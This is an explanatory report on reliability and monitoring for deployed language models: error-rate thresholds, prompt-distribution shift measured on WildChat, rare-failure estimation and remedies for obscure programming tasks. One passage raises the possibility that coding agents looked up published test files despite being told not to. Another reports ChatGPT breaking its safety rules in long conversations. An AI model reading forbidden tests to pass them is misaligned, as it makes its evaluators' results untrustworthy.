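Most of the signals in this section don't directly give the probability that an answer is wrong. To find out how often answers with a semantic entropy of 1.9 bits are wrong on a particular task, someone has to check the model's answers to questions with known solutions. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to use these checks to choose a threshold for accepting answers, given a target error rate. The method calculates the error rate among answers that pass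 each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the loosest threshold that still meets the target. If 6 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be almost 6%. A target of 5% would therefore require a stricter threshold or more test questions.

### Why a threshold can fail on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence threshold chosen on familiar questions works only if the same confidence means the same chance of error on new questions, which may not hold when the inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence about calendar quarters. If it is asked about quarters for a company whose year starts on May 1, it may ignore the start date and report the same confidence, because the question resembles familiar ones. Its answers would then all pass the threshold and be wrong.

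The study of names in financial text shows how abstention can stop working as text becomes less like the training data. On text similar to the training data, answering only the 40% of sentences with the strongest signal cut the share with errors from 34.3% to below 2%. On moderately different text, the share fell from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25% when the model answered few sentences. On the most distant text, about 95% of sentences contained an error. With so few right answers to select, no threshold could help much, and no signal could be used to identify a usefully large group of reliable answers.

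A transferred threshold can also be too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on one multiple-choice exam and applied them to another. With the Qwen and Gemma models, the system accepted no answers, which is safer than accepting bad ones but makes the system useless.

Some methods of estimating a model's confidence are more reliable than others on unfamiliar questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to report better-calibrated confidence on math problems, and the improvement carried over to science and trivia questions, although some miscalibration remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reduced the average calibration error on math questions in new languages to 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But the paper notes that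 its method's statistical guarantee no longer applies when the questions come from a different source.

The most direct remedy is to include unfamiliar cases when setting the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites earlier work by Kamath and colleagues in which a system for predicting errors improved after it was given examples from outside its usual subject. Checking even a modest number of invoices from companies with unusual financial years would show that 95% confidence corresponds to a different accuracy on those invoices.

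Those checked cases can also show whether it is worth referring every input that a detector flags. In the earlier example of 585 alarms, suppose that the model is wrong on 60% of the 90 unfamiliar inputs and 3% of the 495 familiar ones, and that an error is ten times as bad as a referral. Answering them all would produce about 69 errors, which is as bad as 690 referrals, so it is better to refer all 585 even though most of the alarms are false. If the model were wrong on only 40% of the unfamiliar inputs, it would make about 51 errors, which is as bad as 510 referrals, and it would be better to let it answer.

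## Monitoring the prompts a deployed system receives

Detectors that judge one prompt at a time can miss a change in what users ask, because the mix of prompts can shift even when each prompt is ordinary. Suppose a shop tunes an assistant mostly on questions about deliveries, and customers later ask mostly about warranties. No single question looks strange, but most of them are now about a subject that was rare in the tuning data. To notice this, the shop has to compare a set of recent prompts with an older set.

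### A million real prompts, split three ways

Seegmiller and Preum measured such changes in the study mentioned earlier, in which models tuned on one group's prompts usually did worse on another's. Their method, LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift), uses prompts from real users. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024.

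Seegmiller and Preum kept the opening prompt and first response from about 479,000 English conversations, then divided them in three ways:

- **Time.** They cut the data into 12 consecutive blocks of equal size. Training examples came from earlier blocks and test prompts from a later one.
- **User group.** They formed eight groups, based on when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day.
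- **Place.** They chose nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers paired the training sets with test prompts from a different time, user group or place, creating 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user group and 72 for place. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. In each setting, they compared the model tuned on the mismatched data with an "oracle", a model whose training data included prompts from the same source as the test. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better response or declared a tie.

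### Four measures of shift

LENS also compares 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts to measure how much the two sets differ. None of its four measures requires checking an answer.

MAUVE compares how common different kinds of prompt are. A program represents each prompt as a list of numbers, groups similar prompts into clusters and calculates each cluster's share of the two sets, *pₖ* and *qₖ*. It then mixes the sets in some proportion λ, so that *rₖ* = λ*pₖ* + (1 − λ)*qₖ*, and calculates how far each set is from the mixture:

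Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*) and Σ *qₖ* ln(*qₖ*/*rₖ*).

If questions about deliveries fall from 80% of the shop's total to 30% and questions about warranties rise from 20% to 70%, an equal mixture has shares of 55% and 45%, and the two distances are about 0.14 and 0.13. Both would be zero if the shares had not changed. Repeating this for many values of λ gives a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score, which ranges from near 0 for very different sets to near 1 for very similar ones.

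The depth score is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training set as a random training prompt. It is 0.5 when there is no shift and falls as new prompts become less typical. But it can miss a change in the mix of topics. If half of the training prompts were about deliveries and half about warranties, and customers stopped asking about warranties, the remaining prompts could be just as typical as before.

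The other two measures are perplexity, which here shows how poorly the tuned model predicts the new prompts, and BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words the two sets share.

| Sets compared | MAUVE | Depth score | Perplexity | Word overlap (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 |
| Different times | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 |
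| Different places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 |

The random samples are a control, which is necessary for interpreting the BLEU scores. Two random samples have a word overlap of only 0.57, so the overlap of 0.49 between user groups is not as low as it seems on its own.

Comparison with the control may still exaggerate the effect of user groups. The control's two samples came from all the English prompts, so a heavy user's favorite template could appear in both, whereas two user groups never share a user. Even two groups of people chosen at random would therefore probably score below 0.96 on MAUVE, and the study doesn't show by how much.

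Perplexity barely changed across time and user groups. (The reported values are below 1, which is impossible for perplexity as usually defined, so they must be on some other scale.) Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts were hard to predict. Perplexity is also a poor measure of changes in the mix of prompts. A warranty question is equally easy to predict whether such questions are common or rare, so a change in the mix changes the average only if some kinds of question are easier to predict than others.

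### How often the mismatched models lost

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss of 73%, meaning that GPT-4o preferred the oracle's response in 73% of comparisons. This is not a fall in accuracy, because the losing response could still have been correct and useful.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
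| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The result for time is close to even. Equally good models with the same rate of ties would each have lost about 41% of the comparisons, and the mismatched models lost only 3 or 4 percentage points more than that.

MAUVE doesn't rank these harms correctly. Prompts from different times were less similar (0.54) than prompts from different user groups (0.61), but the models lost about half as often on them. The measure was more useful within one kind of shift. As the gap in time between training and test prompts grew, similarity fell and losses tended to rise. The model tuned on prompts from Tokyo also lost less often than average on prompts from California, which were unusually similar for two places. But it still lost 77% of those comparisons, even though the MAUVE score was 0.54, the same as the average score for prompts from different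 times. An operator therefore can't use a score from one kind of shift to predict the damage from another.

Part of the discrepancy comes from how the study defined the oracle. For user groups and places, the study trained the oracle only on the new group, but for time, it used a random sample of everything up to and including the test block. If a model was trained on the first four blocks and the oracle on the first eight, about half of the oracle's examples came from the same four blocks and only an eighth from the newest one. The time results therefore show the benefit of adding some newer data, which should be smaller than the benefit of training only on data from the test block.

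### Can a change in prompts explain a 2% win rate?

The losses across user groups and places are so lopsided that they could occur only if the groups' prompts were very easy to tell apart. The study tested every pair of groups in both directions, so its results can be used to estimate how easy it is to tell their prompts apart.

You could guess which of two user groups a prompt came from by giving it to both groups' models and picking the group whose model gives the winning response, or tossing a coin if they tie. With the reported figures, you would be right in 87% of cases plus half of the 9% that tie, or about 92% of the time. The models receive only the prompt, so it must contain enough information to identify its group at least that reliably.

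This seems unlikely for groups defined by when people arrived and how often they wrote. In one of the study's examples, a medium-volume user asks which eating disorders to cover in a course on nutritional biochemistry. Nothing in the request seems to show how many prompts a day its author sent, and there is no obvious reason why a model tuned on high-volume users would nearly always answer it worse.

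The groups are also imprecise, because the study identified users by their IP addresses. One address may belong to a whole office, and one person may have several. For this reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyzed a later and larger release of WildChat, treats its own results about individual users with caution.

Several other explanations also fall short:

- **Better teachers.** Some groups may have used GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5, so their models learned from better responses. But such a model should win on both groups' prompts, and its wins and losses would roughly cancel out across the two directions.
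- **A biased judge.** GPT-4o might have favored whichever response came first. But the time comparisons used the same judge and came out nearly even.
- **Repeated templates.** Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often reused a template with small changes. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring chat logs, found a whole cluster of WildChat prompts that ask for instructions for the image generator Midjourney. An oracle that practiced on a template would do well when the template appeared in the test, but templates would have to dominate nearly every group to explain an 87% loss rate.

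The appendices don't settle the question. According to them, no test prompt appeared in the oracle's training data, which rules out the simplest form of leakage. But they also give an estimate of 774 hours of training at about two hours per model, which is enough for 387 models rather than 81, so it isn't entirely clear which models the study compared. The study used random samples as a control only for the measures of shift. A similar control for the losses would be to tune two models on random samples, treat one as the oracle, and check that the two perform about equally well.

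The shift in prompts alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 2% win rate, and some difference in how the study trained or tested the two models may have contributed. The evidence that prompts changed is much stronger than the evidence for how much harm the change caused.

Better teachers could also explain some of the result for time, because the oracle always had newer data and the effect couldn't cancel out. Zhao and colleagues report that from January 2024, more WildChat conversations used GPT-4 than GPT-3.5, so later examples often contained better responses as well as different prompts.

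### What happens in general-purpose systems

LENS is most relevant to a company that tunes a small model on its own customers' prompts. Each model in the study learned from only 5,000 or 10,000 examples, all from one period, group or place. The developers of a general-purpose chatbot use far more varied data, so a new group of users is less likely to send requests unlike anything in the post-training data. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one, but a comparison of two sizes of a narrowly tuned model is weak evidence of how a frontier model would do.

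Developers do report problems when people use general-purpose chatbots in new ways. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges than in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that broke its safety rules many messages later. We would expect this if safety training contained few long conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that was the cause or how often the safeguards failed.

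According to the same post, as ChatGPT spread, people turned to it for life advice, coaching and emotional support as well as for search, coding and writing. OpenAI originally aimed for ChatGPT to behave the same way with all users, and later added protections for those under 18.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that newer training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those involving harm to others. These figures come from internal tests of deliberately difficult cases. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how many failures remain.

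Monitoring can easily miss long conversations. Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations had more than ten turns, and LENS used only opening prompts. An operator who samples only opening prompts would miss any failure that appears later in a conversation, so it makes sense to sample long conversations separately.

### Changes that the prompts don't reveal

Some shifts don't appear in any comparison of prompts. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 95% of delivery questions and 70% of warranty questions correctly. With the old mix of 80% deliveries and 20% warranties, its overall accuracy is 90%. With the new mix of 30% and 70%, the shop can reweight the old results to estimate the new accuracy:

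0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%.

But suppose the new questions come from customers of a brand the shop has just bought, whose warranties have different terms. The questions are worded the same way, but the assistant now gets only 40% of warranty questions right. Its true overall accuracy is 56.5%, and no one could have learned this from the prompts.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies such hidden causes. Some are outside the text, such as who wrote it and why. Others are in the text, where a person could see them, but are lost when a program turns the text into numbers.

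They demonstrated the problem with MATH, a set of competition math problems, and two altered versions of it. One version changed only surface details, such as the numbers, while the other changed the logic needed to solve each problem. They estimated GPT-4.1's performance on the altered problems by adjusting its results on the originals. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the one with changed logic.

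The adjustment weights each kind of input by its share of the new data divided by its share of the old. In the shop, the weight is 30/80 = 0.375 for deliveries and 70/20 = 3.5 for warranties. Lin and colleagues calculate the average squared weight over the old data, which would be 1 if the two sets looked identical and is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² ≈ 2.6 for the shop. For MATH and the version with changed logic, most of the weaker language models they tried gave a value close to 1, so a monitor based on those models would have reported almost no shift. The difference measured with GPT-4.1 was much larger. A small, cheap model may therefore be a poor choice for representing prompts when small details can change the right answer.

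Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on how bad the true result could be:

worst-case loss = adjusted loss + *ρ C_Y C_D σ ν*.

*ν* is the square root of the average squared weight, and *σ* is the size of the errors in predicting the loss from the observed variables. Both can be calculated from the data. The other three terms describe the hidden variables: how much they would help predict mistakes (*C_Y*), how much they would help distinguish the new data from the old (*C_D*), and how closely those two effects are related (*ρ*). An operator has to assume values for these, perhaps by hiding a known variable and measuring how much it mattered. The formula gives a systematic but pessimistic estimate, and someone still has to check answers to new prompts to measure the actual accuracy.

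### Why testing misses rare failures

Even a long series of successful tests leaves room for many failures once a system is in use. If each prompt has a chance *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the tests at 95% confidence, which is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

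After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. At a million prompts a day, that could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

Even this limit applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of live prompts come from a new group of users, and the system fails on 20% of those prompts. That is 2,000 failures a day, twice the limit. A random sample of 3,000 live prompts would include about 30 from this group and produce about six failures. A test set written before the group arrived would include none of its prompts and might produce no failures.

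One remedy is to test a new model on prompts from recent use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations this way to forecast how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave. The sample left out business customers, the API, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files, among other things, so the paper says its estimates best represent the remaining traffic. An operator using a similar sample should list what it excludes, because an unfamiliar use could easily be in the excluded traffic.

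### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) show in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* how to estimate the probability of outputs that ordinary testing would almost never produce. They studied how often a small model trained on children's stories would continue a story with very hard-to-read text.

Their method deliberately makes the rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. A program cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending and decides whether to keep it, with a preference for endings that are harder to read. Each result then counts in proportion to

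weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the biased procedure.

For example, if an ending normally has a one-in-a-million chance but has a one-in-a-hundred chance under the biased procedure, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. With about the same amount of generated text (400 million tokens), the method could measure probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling. The estimates for the rarest outputs were less certain, but probably of the right order of magnitude.

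Some of the rare stories were very different from the training data but had a fairly high probability. In one, the name "Trurururu" turned into a long string of repeated syllables. Perplexity can easily miss repetition like this. Dorman and colleagues suggest counting repeated tokens as a warning sign, which takes little compute.

The main experiment used a single story opening, so it measures rare responses to one prompt and not rare prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address differences between prompts. They estimate the chance that each test prompt will produce a harmful response, take the ten riskiest prompts and project how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. The projection assumes that, for very risky prompts,

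ln(share of prompts with a score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

where *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*) and *p* is the chance of a harmful response. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten riskiest prompts and then extend the line. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Many tiny risks can also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

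*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method for measuring such small probabilities. It periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished responses that seem most likely to lead to the rare event. On safety tests, including tests of large modern models, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling.

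These methods can't find a kind of prompt that is missing from the tests. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution. They warn that users may put models to new uses and attackers may adapt. Monitoring is therefore necessary even after very thorough testing.

### A monitoring routine

There is no agreed standard for how much change should trigger an alarm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with developers, evaluators and other experts. Workshop participants asked how to set baselines, choose thresholds and tell when a model has become stale. The following routine is a reasonable starting point.

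1. **Save a baseline sample.** Use prompts from a period when people checked the system's answers and found them good enough, or the prompts used for tuning. Record the date, language, product and kind of customer, because these may explain a later change. Keep the odd prompts too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations that were too ambiguous to classify, which may suit a study of ordinary use but would remove some of the inputs that a monitor should find.

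2. **Measure normal variation with random splits.** Divide the baseline in two at random, calculate the similarity of the halves and repeat this several hundred times. Keep each user's prompts in the same half, so that one person's template can't make the halves look alike. Then compare several ordinary weeks with each other, since holidays and product launches cause changes that a random split won't show.

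3. **Set an alarm level.** Suppose only 1% of normal comparisons score below 0.90 on MAUVE. An alarm at 0.90 would then go off by chance about once every two years with weekly checks, or three or four times a year with daily ones. Use the same number of prompts each time, because the size of the sample can affect the score.

4. **Track individual clusters as well as the overall score.** If a new group sends 0.5% of prompts, a sample of 1,000 will contain only about five of them, and the overall score will hardly move. In a sample of 20,000, the group would contribute about 100 prompts. If the cluster they belong to usually has about 20, the increase is far too large to be chance. Track long conversations separately, and look for clusters that didn't exist in the baseline.

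5. **Have people review the flagged clusters.** Reviewers should read 20 or 30 prompts from each cluster, along with the responses, and decide whether the subject, the wording or the right answer has changed. They should also check a small random sample from clusters that raised no alarm, because hidden changes like the new warranty terms can affect prompts that look familiar.

Operators who can't let staff read customers' prompts may be able to monitor descriptions of the prompts instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that does this for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The system calibrates its drift score with a permutation test, which pools the old and new data, shuffles them many times, and checks whether the real difference is larger than the differences after shuffling. It can also generate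 artificial prompts that match the descriptions, for reviewers to read.

Another model can help check responses if people measure its mistakes. Suppose a model grades 10,000 responses and marks 4% as wrong. In a random sample of 500 of those responses, it marks 5% as wrong, but human reviewers find that 8% are. The model's figure for the sample is 3 percentage points too low, so a better estimate for all 10,000 is 4% + 3% = 7%.

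*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines human and model labels to decide when to raise an alarm. In one test, the researchers gave a small question-answering model harder prompts partway through, and the combined labels led to a much earlier alarm. More accurate grading models also gave tighter estimates of the error rate. The human sample has to include recent prompts, because a new kind of request may be as far outside the grading model's training distribution as it is outside that of the model being graded.

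## Getting reliable work from a model on an unfamiliar task

When a model does badly on a rare kind of task, it makes sense to try the quickest remedies first. Changing a prompt takes minutes, while fine-tuning a model can take weeks. The table lists the main remedies, roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Remedy | When to try it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the task | It translates exactly into a more common task | The answer fits the restated task but not the original |
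| Add documentation or examples | The model lacks a rule or format but knows similar ones | The output still breaks the format or follows a more common rule |
| Look up facts | The answer is in a document | Changing the document doesn't change the answer |
| Allow longer reasoning | The task has several steps and the prompt has few distractions | Longer answers are less accurate |
| Add tools and checks | A program can do or verify part of the work | Answers pass the model's own tests but fail others |
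| Fine-tune | The task is frequent and stable | New variants fail, or ordinary tasks get worse |

Switching to a stronger model is another option, and it can also affect whether the other remedies work. The best evidence comes from two experiments with programming languages that almost nobody uses.

### Two experiments with obscure programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or checking whether brackets balance. The models had to write their solutions in esoteric languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests for the problem.

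The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. The table shows the highest score any model reached in each language with any of five kinds of prompt.

| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects tagged with it | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that change numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
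| Befunge-98 | One-character commands on a grid, which can run in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | A few basic functions applied to each other | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose characters hold numbers | 11 | 2.5% |

A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The best agent, GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting, averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. Only GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were in both studies.

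| Language | GPT-5.4, best prompt | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5, best prompt | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

(The second study's appendix lists Kimi's identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", so the two Kimi versions may not be identical.)

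GPT-5.4 scores 78.2% and Kimi 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in popular Python projects. Someone using these scores to choose between them would not have expected such different results in Brainfuck.

The studies differed in several ways, and any of these could have affected the scores.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | The model had to type it in the obscure language | The agent could write another program to produce it |
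| Running code | Never, or after each of up to five attempts | As often as the agent liked |
| Feedback from the graded tests | With some prompts, the actual and expected output | How many tests passed, but not their contents |
| Graded attempts | One, or up to five | Up to three |
| Earlier work | Each problem started afresh | Files from earlier problems stayed available |
| Language guide | Full documentation | A short reference card with common patterns and mistakes |
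| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |

The second study describes its tests as private, but Sharma and Chopra say they published the tests with their benchmark. Trusting the agents' high scores therefore also means assuming that they didn't look the tests up. The agents worked in isolated workspaces and were told not to read the test files.

Sharma and Chopra planned to test models again on November 1, 2026, with new private problems. No results seem to have appeared, and neither study includes the newest models.

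### Are these languages unfamiliar or just hard?

One objection is that anyone would find these languages hard, however much they practiced. Python needs one short line to add two numbers. One agent's Brainfuck program for the same job was 24,500 characters long, because Brainfuck has no built-in way to read, add or print multi-digit numbers. The two languages therefore differ in difficulty as well as in how familiar they are to the model.

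Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't usually reduce leading models to single-digit scores. They point out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, and that models also do well in programming languages such as Rust, which are less common than Python but still widely used.

This reply is only partly convincing. Success at olympiad problems shows that models can handle difficult ideas, but the objection is about the languages, and the Python scores had already shown that the 80 problems were not too difficult. Sharma and Chopra even describe the languages' deliberately strange syntax as a more important cause than the shortage of training data.

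The scores also don't follow rarity closely. Whitespace has more tagged projects than Befunge-98, yet no model solved anything in Whitespace, and the highest score was in Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment. Researchers could invent a language, hold its complexity fixed and vary how much of it a model saw in training.

CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) uses an invented programming language that its creator keeps private, which removes doubts about whether models have seen it before. A model receives one example program and its output, then has up to 50 tries to learn the language by running code. Nine of the first 16 models solved only a sixth of the problems, the same share that requires no knowledge of the language. But the benchmark provides no manual, so a model could fail because it is bad at exploring.

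The obscure languages are still useful for comparing remedies, since it helps to know what works on a task that is both rare and awkward. They are weaker evidence of how much rarity alone lowers performance.

### Restating the task in familiar terms

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck and Befunge-98 directly. Instead, they wrote Python programs that produced the code, a technique called metaprogramming.

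A small example shows the idea. In Brainfuck, "+" adds 1 to the number in the current memory cell, "-" subtracts 1, and "." prints the character that has that number as its code. The code for "H" is 72 and the code for "i" is 105. This Python program writes a Brainfuck program that prints "Hi":

```python
text = "Hi"
current = 0
program = ""
for letter in text:
    change = ord(letter) - current
    program += ("+" if change > 0 else "-") * abs(change) + "."
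    current = ord(letter)
print(program)
```

The result is 72 plus signs, a dot, 33 more plus signs and another dot. A model that typed this directly could easily lose count. Python does the counting reliably, and printing a different message only requires changing the first line.

Claude Opus 4.6 switched to this method, which its instructions hadn't suggested, after its hand-written 1,884-character program for adding two numbers failed the tests. Opus then wrote a Python library that tracked what each memory cell contained and could handle long and negative numbers. The library generated a 24,500-character program that passed, and Opus reused it on later problems.

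Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forbidding it. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, a drop of about 63 percentage points, and Opus fell from 64 to 27. The researchers enforced the ban by taking away the agents' command line, so part of the drop could be due to losing other useful abilities, such as writing scripts to test their work.

The agents didn't need to use Python. When they had to write their generators in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems and Opus solved 63. When they had to use Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 79 and Opus solved 55.

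These results help explain the difference between the two studies. GPT-5.4 solved 5 Brainfuck problems with its best prompt in the first study, 29 as an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, and 79 as an agent that could generate it from a familiar language. Files, repeated runs and the other changes seem to have helped considerably, but generating the code helped more.

Telling a weaker agent about the method helped little. Three agents received written advice based on the strongest agents' work. In another condition, they also received a small library of working helper code, which contained no solutions to the test problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

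| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently could use the method but couldn't build the parts it required. Haiku couldn't use it even with those parts. The helper code came from agents that had worked on the same 80 problems, so it probably suited those problems unusually well. A library written for different work would help a company less, but the company could still have a strong model write the difficult code once and a cheaper model use it afterwards.

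Restating can also help with tasks outside programming. The accountants whose financial year starts on May 1 could ask the model to subtract four from the month number and then give the ordinary calendar quarter, so that its habit of using the calendar year leads to the right answer. August, for example, becomes April, which is correctly placed in the second quarter.

The main risk is a translation error. Subtracting four from April gives month 0, which has to become December, and a model that misses this may put April in the first quarter instead of the fourth. The accountants should therefore test dates on both sides of each boundary. They should also compare the final answers with the original rule, because a mistranslated task can produce consistent answers that are all wrong.

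### Adding documentation and worked examples

If a task can't easily be restated, the next step is to give the model the information it lacks. In the first study, every prompt included documentation for the language, and the best score with documentation alone was 5 out of 80 problems (6.2%).

Adding three solved examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which matches the average change in the best score for each language. Across all 25 combinations of model and language, solved problems rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000, a gain of 0.25 points. Repeated attempts didn't help much either. With eight tries at each problem and no examples, GPT-5.4 solved 8.8% of the Befunge-98 problems, compared with 5.0% on a single try.

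Examples worked better in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper. The languages tested included Pyth, in which one-character commands stand for Python operations. The researchers had a model write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.8% on Pyth and from 51% to 65% on Minipy, a language closely related to Python.

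Sharma and Chopra attribute the contrast to how closely each language resembles Python. An example can show a model which Python operation a Pyth command stands for, but no Python operation corresponds to moving around a Befunge grid. This is plausible, but the examples also differed. The Pyth examples were solutions to similar problems from the same benchmark, while the three examples in EsoLang-Bench covered basic features such as loops and printing. Examples that closely resembled the test problems might have helped more in EsoLang-Bench too.

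People have to check some of a model's answers anyway, so they can save the correct ones and reuse them as examples. The examples should vary in everything except the rule they are meant to teach. If the task is to assign invoices to fiscal quarters and every example is from August, a model could learn that the answer is always the second quarter. Anyone testing the model should also keep the example invoices out of the test set, or they will overestimate the improvement.

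The kind of error a model makes can show what help it still needs. When GPT-5.4 had only the documentation, 70% to 100% of its programs in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare had syntax errors that kept them from running. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% failed that way, and the most common problem was a program that ran but gave the wrong result. Invalid output suggests that the model needs a template, more examples of the format, or a program that produces the format for it. Valid but wrong output suggests that the model can't carry out the procedure, so more examples of the format probably won't help.

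Whitespace shows how a formatting problem can look like a deeper one. Models that Sharma and Chopra told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks still added visible text, such as an English introduction. In the second study, agents could use a script to write the invisible characters, and even Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the problems. Haiku probably had more trouble typing Whitespace than learning it. In the first paper, any visible character makes a program invalid, while agents in the second were told that such characters are ignored. Stray English could still ruin a program under the second rule, because the spaces between the words would count as code.

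### Looking up rare facts

Giving the model documentation works when someone knows in advance which document it needs. Questions about thousands of products or patients require retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages in a collection and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

Retrieval suits arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out. It also helps when the right answer has changed since training, as with the question about Messi's team. It can't help if nobody has written the fact down. It is also less useful for procedures. The models in EsoLang-Bench had the full documentation in their prompts and still failed.

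Before building a search system, it is worth pasting the right passage into the prompt by hand for about 50 questions. If the model still gets many answers wrong, better search won't solve the problem.

Suppose the model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the right passage and 20% when it doesn't, and the search finds the right passage 90% of the time. The overall accuracy is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%.

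Failed searches account for 8 of the 12.5 points of error, so improving the search would help more than improving the model. Having the model decline when no passage contains the answer would also prevent many of those errors.

A model can also ignore a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. A user can test for this by changing a detail in the passage, such as a warranty's length from 24 months to 19, and asking the model how long the warranty lasts. If the model still answers 24, it is relying on its training or on another passage in the prompt.

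Irrelevant passages can distract the model, so adding more passages isn't always safer. Gema and colleagues mention loosely related search results as one reason for studying distractions, and found that some models became more distracted the longer they reasoned.

### Allowing longer reasoning

Longer reasoning often helps with rare tasks and obscure facts, as in the earlier recall tests. But on some tasks, it makes answers worse. Researchers call this inverse scaling in test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering).

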